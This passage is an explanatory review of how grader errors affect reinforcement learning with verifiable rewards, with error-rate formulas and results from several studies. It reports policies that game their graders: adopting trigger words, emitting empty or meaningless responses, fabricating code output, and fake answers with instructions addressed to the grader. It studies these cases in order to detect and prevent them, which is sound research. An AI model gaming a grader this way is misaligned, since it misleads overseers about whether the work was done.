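A wrong verdict on a fixed test set only lowers the grader's score. In reinforcement learning, each verdict also changes the policy, which then writes different responses for the grader to judge. The damage from a grader's mistakes therefore depends partly on what the policy can learn from them.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a grader makes its mistakes at random, with a false positive rate of F and a false negative rate of N. The expected reward is then 1 − N for a correct response and F for an incorrect one. The gap between them is

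J = (1 − N) − F = 1 − F − N.

A perfect grader has a J of 1. Gupta and Joshi show how J enters Group Relative Policy Optimization, the training method described in the first section. If a share c of a group's responses is correct, the expected mean reward is c(1 − N) + (1 − c)F, which simplifies to F + cJ. Subtracting this mean from each response's expected reward gives

- (1 − N) − (F + cJ) = (1 − c)J for a correct response
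- F − (F + cJ) = −cJ for an incorrect response.

A perfect grader would give correct responses 1 − c and incorrect responses −c, so random errors multiply both values by J. If J is positive, the policy still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. If J is zero, correct and incorrect responses receive the same reward on average, and the policy learns nothing useful. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

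In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a grader's mistakes with these two rates. The table uses the rates that Gupta and Joshi report for two graders on MATH-500. The last two columns give the weights after dividing by the group's standard deviation, for a large group in which a quarter of the responses are correct.

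| Grader | F | N | J | Weight, correct | Weight, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | +1.61 | −0.54 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | +0.76 | −0.25 |

The rule-based checker loses 7% of the signal, and the language model loses more than half. Running the rules first and the model second doesn't help here. If the two make mistakes independently, together they miss 1.7% of correct answers but accept 33.6% of incorrect ones, so J is 0.647, which is lower than for the rules alone.

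If a checker has no false positives, using a model to recheck the answers it rejects raises J only if the model's false positive rate is lower than the share of all correct answers that the checker rejects but the model accepts. Here the checker missed 10.4% of correct answers and the model accepted 83.8% of those, so the limit is 0.104 × 0.838, or 8.7%. On general science, where Math-Verify missed 53% of correct answers, a model with the same recall could have a false positive rate of up to 44% and still raise J.

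#### Tests of the random-error theory

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues analyse when random errors only slow learning and when they reverse it. Gupta and Joshi report that their experiments on code generation agree with the predictions based on J, except that false positives do more harm than false negatives. At J = 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

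Some policies tolerate a lot of noise. The survey describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though J was higher, at 0.4, so something other than J must explain the difference.

If errors only slow learning, more computation should make up for them. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on grade-school word problems with two small Qwen2.5 models, and the accuracy gap remained even with many more responses per question. Many training recipes penalise the policy for moving far from the original model. With such a penalty, the theory predicts that the policy settles at a level that depends on J, so longer training may not close the gap.

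#### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows both rates can correct for them by replacing each verdict r with (r − F)/J, which makes the expected reward 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. For the language model in the table, an acceptance becomes 1.32 and a rejection −0.67. This has no effect before the group normalisation, which cancels any constant subtracted from all the rewards or used to divide them, so corrections have to come afterwards. They also amplify noise when J is small.

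Cai and colleagues propose two corrections, one that needs both error rates and one that needs only N. They estimate N during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small model. With real graders, the gain over a rule-based reward was 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO* also estimates how often rewards are wrong and adjusts for it, with gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics. Both methods assume that every incorrect response is equally likely to be marked correct. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method on grader mistakes that a policy can learn to trigger.

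### What better graders add

Huang and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on the DeepscaleR mathematics problems. With Math-Verify as the only grader, its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0%. They then had an untrained reasoning grader, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, recheck the answers that Math-Verify rejected. The average reached 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer.

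Nearly two-thirds of that 2.3-point gain came from two benchmarks, Minerva Math and AIME 2024, and AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. On general science, adding General-Verifier as a backup to the rules raised the policy's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, from 41.4% to 45.0%. A larger gain makes sense there because the rules miss many more correct answers, but 3.6 points is only about seven questions.

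Other gains are similar or smaller. Gupta and Joshi report that the small grader in *TinyV* raised its policy's average score from 51.82 to 54.46 by accepting correct answers that the rules had rejected. xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify on static tests, but policies trained with it as the reward scored only 0.8 points higher. One possible reason is that policies adapt to the checker. The survey mentions policies that learned to put their answers in a LaTeX box so that Math-Verify would accept them. Math-Verify then rejects fewer correct answers, which leaves fewer errors for a better grader to fix.

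Small gains are also hard to interpret because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model as the policy. In one of these studies, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the test may have been in the model's training data. The model could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

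#### Graders that made the policy worse

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with graders of different quality and tested it on three mathematics benchmarks. According to Gupta and Joshi, training with language-model graders that scored 81% or less on VerifyBench made the model worse than it was before training, while training with those that scored 92% or more improved it. Half the responses in VerifyBench are correct, so a grader's J there is twice its accuracy minus 1.

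| Grader | Accuracy on VerifyBench | J | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.95% | 0.22 | Worse |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.10% | 0.62 | Worse |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00% | 0.84 | Better |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.80% | 0.90 | Better |

Yan and colleagues conclude that VerifyBench scores are a good guide to a grader's value in training. The ranking supports this, but the losses are surprising. All four graders have a positive J, so all four policies should have improved if the graders' errors were random. Low overall accuracy can't explain the losses either, because Huang and colleagues' policy gained 14 points from training with Math-Verify, which scored only 67% on VerifyBench.

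*Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports a more extreme case, in which the Meta team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two sets of problems, DeepscaleR and Principia, with three graders. Before training, the model averaged 13.31% across the paper's benchmarks. DeepscaleR's answers are mostly numbers and other simple forms, which are much easier to grade than Principia's.

| Training problems | Math-Verify | General-Verifier | GPT-OSS-120B |
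|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 28.67% | 29.93% | 30.45% |
| Principia | 16.30% | 9.54% | 31.80% |

The choice of grader made less than two points of difference when the answers were easy, but 22 points when they were hard. Training on hard answers with General-Verifier made the policy worse, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage on the Principia problems because the team had also used it to write the reference answers, but that can't explain why training with General-Verifier made the policy worse.

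On the Meta team's own hand-labelled test, General-Verifier accepted about 93% of the correct answers and 15% of the incorrect ones (a J of about 0.78). The team suggests that even a slightly imperfect grader can badly damage training, but random errors at those rates would have slowed the policy's learning without making the policy worse. Either General-Verifier made many more mistakes on this policy's answers than on the test answers, or the policy found ways to trigger the same grading mistakes repeatedly.

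### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by adding errors to a perfect grader. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer. Both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with the perfect grader. They then repeated the training with one kind of grading error at a time.

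| Planted mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts numbers close to the reference | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite word | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts anything containing a certain programming term | Collapses |

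In the last case, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for the perfect grader. The false positive rate had been very low at the start.

Suppose a group of eight responses to a hard question contains one correct response and one wrong response with a word that makes the grader accept it. The grader accepts only these two, and each gets a weight of about +1.7, as in the first section's example. The update makes both kinds of response more common. But a response with the word always gets a reward of 1, while a genuine attempt without it gets 1 only when it is correct, which at the start is one time in five. The word therefore becomes more common, so F rises from a negligible level towards 1 and J falls close to 0. The policy then has nothing left to learn from because nearly every response in a group gets the same reward.

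Random false positives can't spread in this way. They also reward wrong answers, but no feature of a response makes a false positive more likely, so the policy can't learn to trigger them.

#### Why some triggers stall training and others ruin it

The two words had different effects because the policy wrote different text around them. Responses with the polite word mostly contained normal, correct arithmetic. With the programming term, the policy learned to write code it couldn't run and to make up the output.

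Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage, the average weight that a perfect grader would give to the responses containing the trigger. In a group of four responses, two of them correct, each correct response has a weight of +1 and each incorrect one has a weight of −1. If the trigger appears in both correct responses and one incorrect one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If it appears only in an incorrect one, the value is −1.

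They then ran separate trainings with many different three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases caused collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and caused training to stall if it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive advantage also spread, because the policy learned them along with correct habits. Rare phrases with a negative advantage disappeared before they did harm.

A grader with a lower error rate can even produce a less accurate policy. With a reference answer of 79.637 and a tolerance of 10%, the grader accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. When the team allowed errors on only one side of the reference, the grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policy ended up less accurate, especially when it was OLMo. One-sided errors probably train the policy to give answers that are consistently too high or too low.

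#### Why false negatives do less harm

A policy can learn to avoid false negatives, and it rarely loses accuracy by doing so. When the grader rejected every answer in English, it rejected nearly all correct answers at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. False negatives do lasting damage when the policy can't avoid them. For example, if the grader rejects every answer in one subject, the policy gets no reward for learning that subject.

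Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from 58 studies. They find that the structure of the errors determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, while the error rate mostly determines how much harm a given kind of error does. They place wrong reference answers between the other two kinds of error. A policy can't cause a reference to be wrong, but it learns the wrong answer when its own answer happens to match that reference. In a study that replaced references with a model's own wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

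Their distinction between random and learnable errors also explains much of the disagreement over how good a grader needs to be. The studies that found imperfect graders good enough mostly used random errors. There is less evidence on learnable errors, and the clearest comes from arithmetic with planted mistakes, which are simpler than a real grader's.

### When a policy hacks a reasoning grader

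Huang and colleagues saw a policy find such mistakes by itself. They expected the fine-tuned version of the small DeepSeek grader to be a better reward than the original because it was more accurate on their static test. But the policy trained with it averaged only 55.6%, compared with 55.0% for rules alone.

To find out why, they took 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, had the policy answer them, and graded the answers with both the fine-tuned grader and GPT-4o. The two sets of rewards agreed for about 450 steps. Then the fine-tuned grader's rewards jumped, GPT-4o's fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had stopped answering the questions, and most of the responses that the grader wrongly accepted were either nearly empty or long stretches of meaningless text. The 55.6% comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect this collapse.

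The same grader failed on two other training sets. On Skywork-OR1, its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's at about step 400, and the policy's best average was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for rules alone. On general science, the rewards diverged at about step 200, and the policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below its score before training.

A direct grader did much better. With xVerify-3B applied after the rules, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's average reward throughout training. The policy's AIME 2024 score was still at its highest, 21.7%, at step 550. However, the run continued for only about 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned reasoning grader had failed.

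#### Testing graders with non-answers

The team also tested graders directly, using 471 questions and 13 kinds of fake answer, including empty symbols, meaningless text, formatting code, misleading openings and instructions addressed to the grader. The table summarises the six kinds they report in most detail.

| Grader | Writes reasoning | Average accepted | Highest for one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
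| xVerify-3B | No | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | Yes | 14.2% | 28.5% |
| Fine-tuned DeepSeek, 1.5B | Yes | 22.4% | 35.0% |
| Untrained DeepSeek, 1.5B | Yes | 18.4% | 25.5% |
| Untrained DeepSeek, 7B | Yes | 14.9% | 42.9% |
| Untrained DeepSeek, 32B | Yes | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Yes | 16.4% | 37.8% |

These rates don't predict which graders a policy will hack, although a grader that accepts a fifth of all fake answers is clearly unsafe. The untrained DeepSeek grader was nearly as easy to fool as the fine-tuned one, but the training run that used it showed no hacking. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the untrained grader's flaws, but the same policy found very similar flaws in the fine-tuned version.

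Chance may have affected the results of Huang and colleagues' comparison. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a team trained ten policies against the same yes-or-no judge, changing only the random seed. Five of the ten collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Huang and colleagues' comparison would be much stronger with several runs per grader.

### Whether reasoning protects a grader

These results seem to conflict with the ByteDance Seed team's statement that written reasoning reduced reward hacking. Huang and colleagues recommend direct graders because they found them harder to fool. Several differences between the two projects could explain the conflict.

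*Seed1.5-Thinking* supports its statement with accuracy on fixed examples, which doesn't measure reward hacking. Huang and colleagues tracked the rewards during training, so their evidence is more direct, but it covers only small graders.

A grader's size could matter a great deal. In the table, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek grader accepted about an eighth as many fake answers as the 1.5-billion version, and ByteDance could afford a much larger grader than an academic team. But size isn't enough, as the result for Qwen2.5-Math-72B shows. The good result for Qwen2.5-72B may not be repeated elsewhere, since in another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled it 66.8% of the time on average.

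The graders' training also differed. Huang and colleagues trained their grader on a small model's gradings of responses to about 1,000 questions. A much stronger model had written those responses, so probably few or none were empty or meaningless. The Seed team used reinforcement learning instead, and xVerify's training examples came from 19 models. That variety may explain xVerify's resistance as much as its lack of reasoning does.

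Other teams have made graders more robust by adding bad responses to the training data. Gupta and Joshi report that fine-tuning one judge on inputs known to fool it prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without this step. A new search still found inputs that the improved judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

The effect of the policy's strength is harder to predict. A stronger policy can produce more kinds of response, so it has more chances to find a flaw, which would make ByteDance's grader easier to hack. But a stronger policy also earns more reward from honest answers. According to the survey, hacking takes hold most easily when honest answers rarely earn reward, because a trick then earns much more than an attempt at the problem.

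Evidence from creative writing, where judges have no reference answer, partly supports each side. In one study in the survey, policies hacked judges that didn't reason at every size. Reasoning made the obvious tricks fail, but policies trained against reasoning judges found better ones. These policies also earned high scores from a stronger judge, partly because their tricks worked on it too.

None of this shows that reasoning itself makes a grader easier or harder to hack. To find out, a team would need to train one model to grade with and without reasoning, using the same examples, including fake answers, and then train several policies against each version.

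### Measuring errors during training

A grader's error rates measured before training may soon be out of date, because the policy's responses change as it trains. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the false positive rate for near misses rose from a modest level to almost 100% within about 50 steps, although the grader never changed. Developers therefore need to measure F and N on the policy's current responses.

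Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one grader's false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model being graded became stronger. The grader also rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. It had no reference answer, and the study didn't involve training, so the figures may overstate the change for graders that compare answers against a reference. The survey found no direct measurement for such graders.

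One way to detect hacking is to compare the average training reward with the share of responses that a more trusted grader accepts, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. If the trusted grader is right, the difference is

(1 − c)F − cN.

On general science, the difference reached about 0.2. If 40% of the responses were correct and the grader rejected none of them, F would have been about a third.

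The formula also shows that false positives and false negatives can cancel in this check. If half the responses are correct and both error rates are 10%, the difference is zero. The small difference in the xVerify run therefore rules out widespread hacking but not a moderate number of errors in both directions. Comparing the two graders' verdicts on each response would reveal those errors.

Gupta and Joshi recommend that papers report both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and results for both the final and best checkpoints. They also recommend testing model graders with adversarial inputs and using policies from more than one family. If Huang and colleagues had reported only the best checkpoint, their hacked run would have looked like a slight improvement over the rules.

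A trusted grader can also help prevent hacking. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with the perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect grader on every tenth step was enough to turn most stalled runs into slow ones, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty grader therefore accepted almost everything, and the policies learned only from the perfect one.

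No perfect grader exists for real STEM questions, and the trusted grader may have the same flaws as the one it checks. In the study where stock phrases fooled Qwen2.5-72B, they also fooled GPT-4o 14.6% of the time. People therefore still need to read a sample of the accepted responses, particularly when the training reward rises suddenly.
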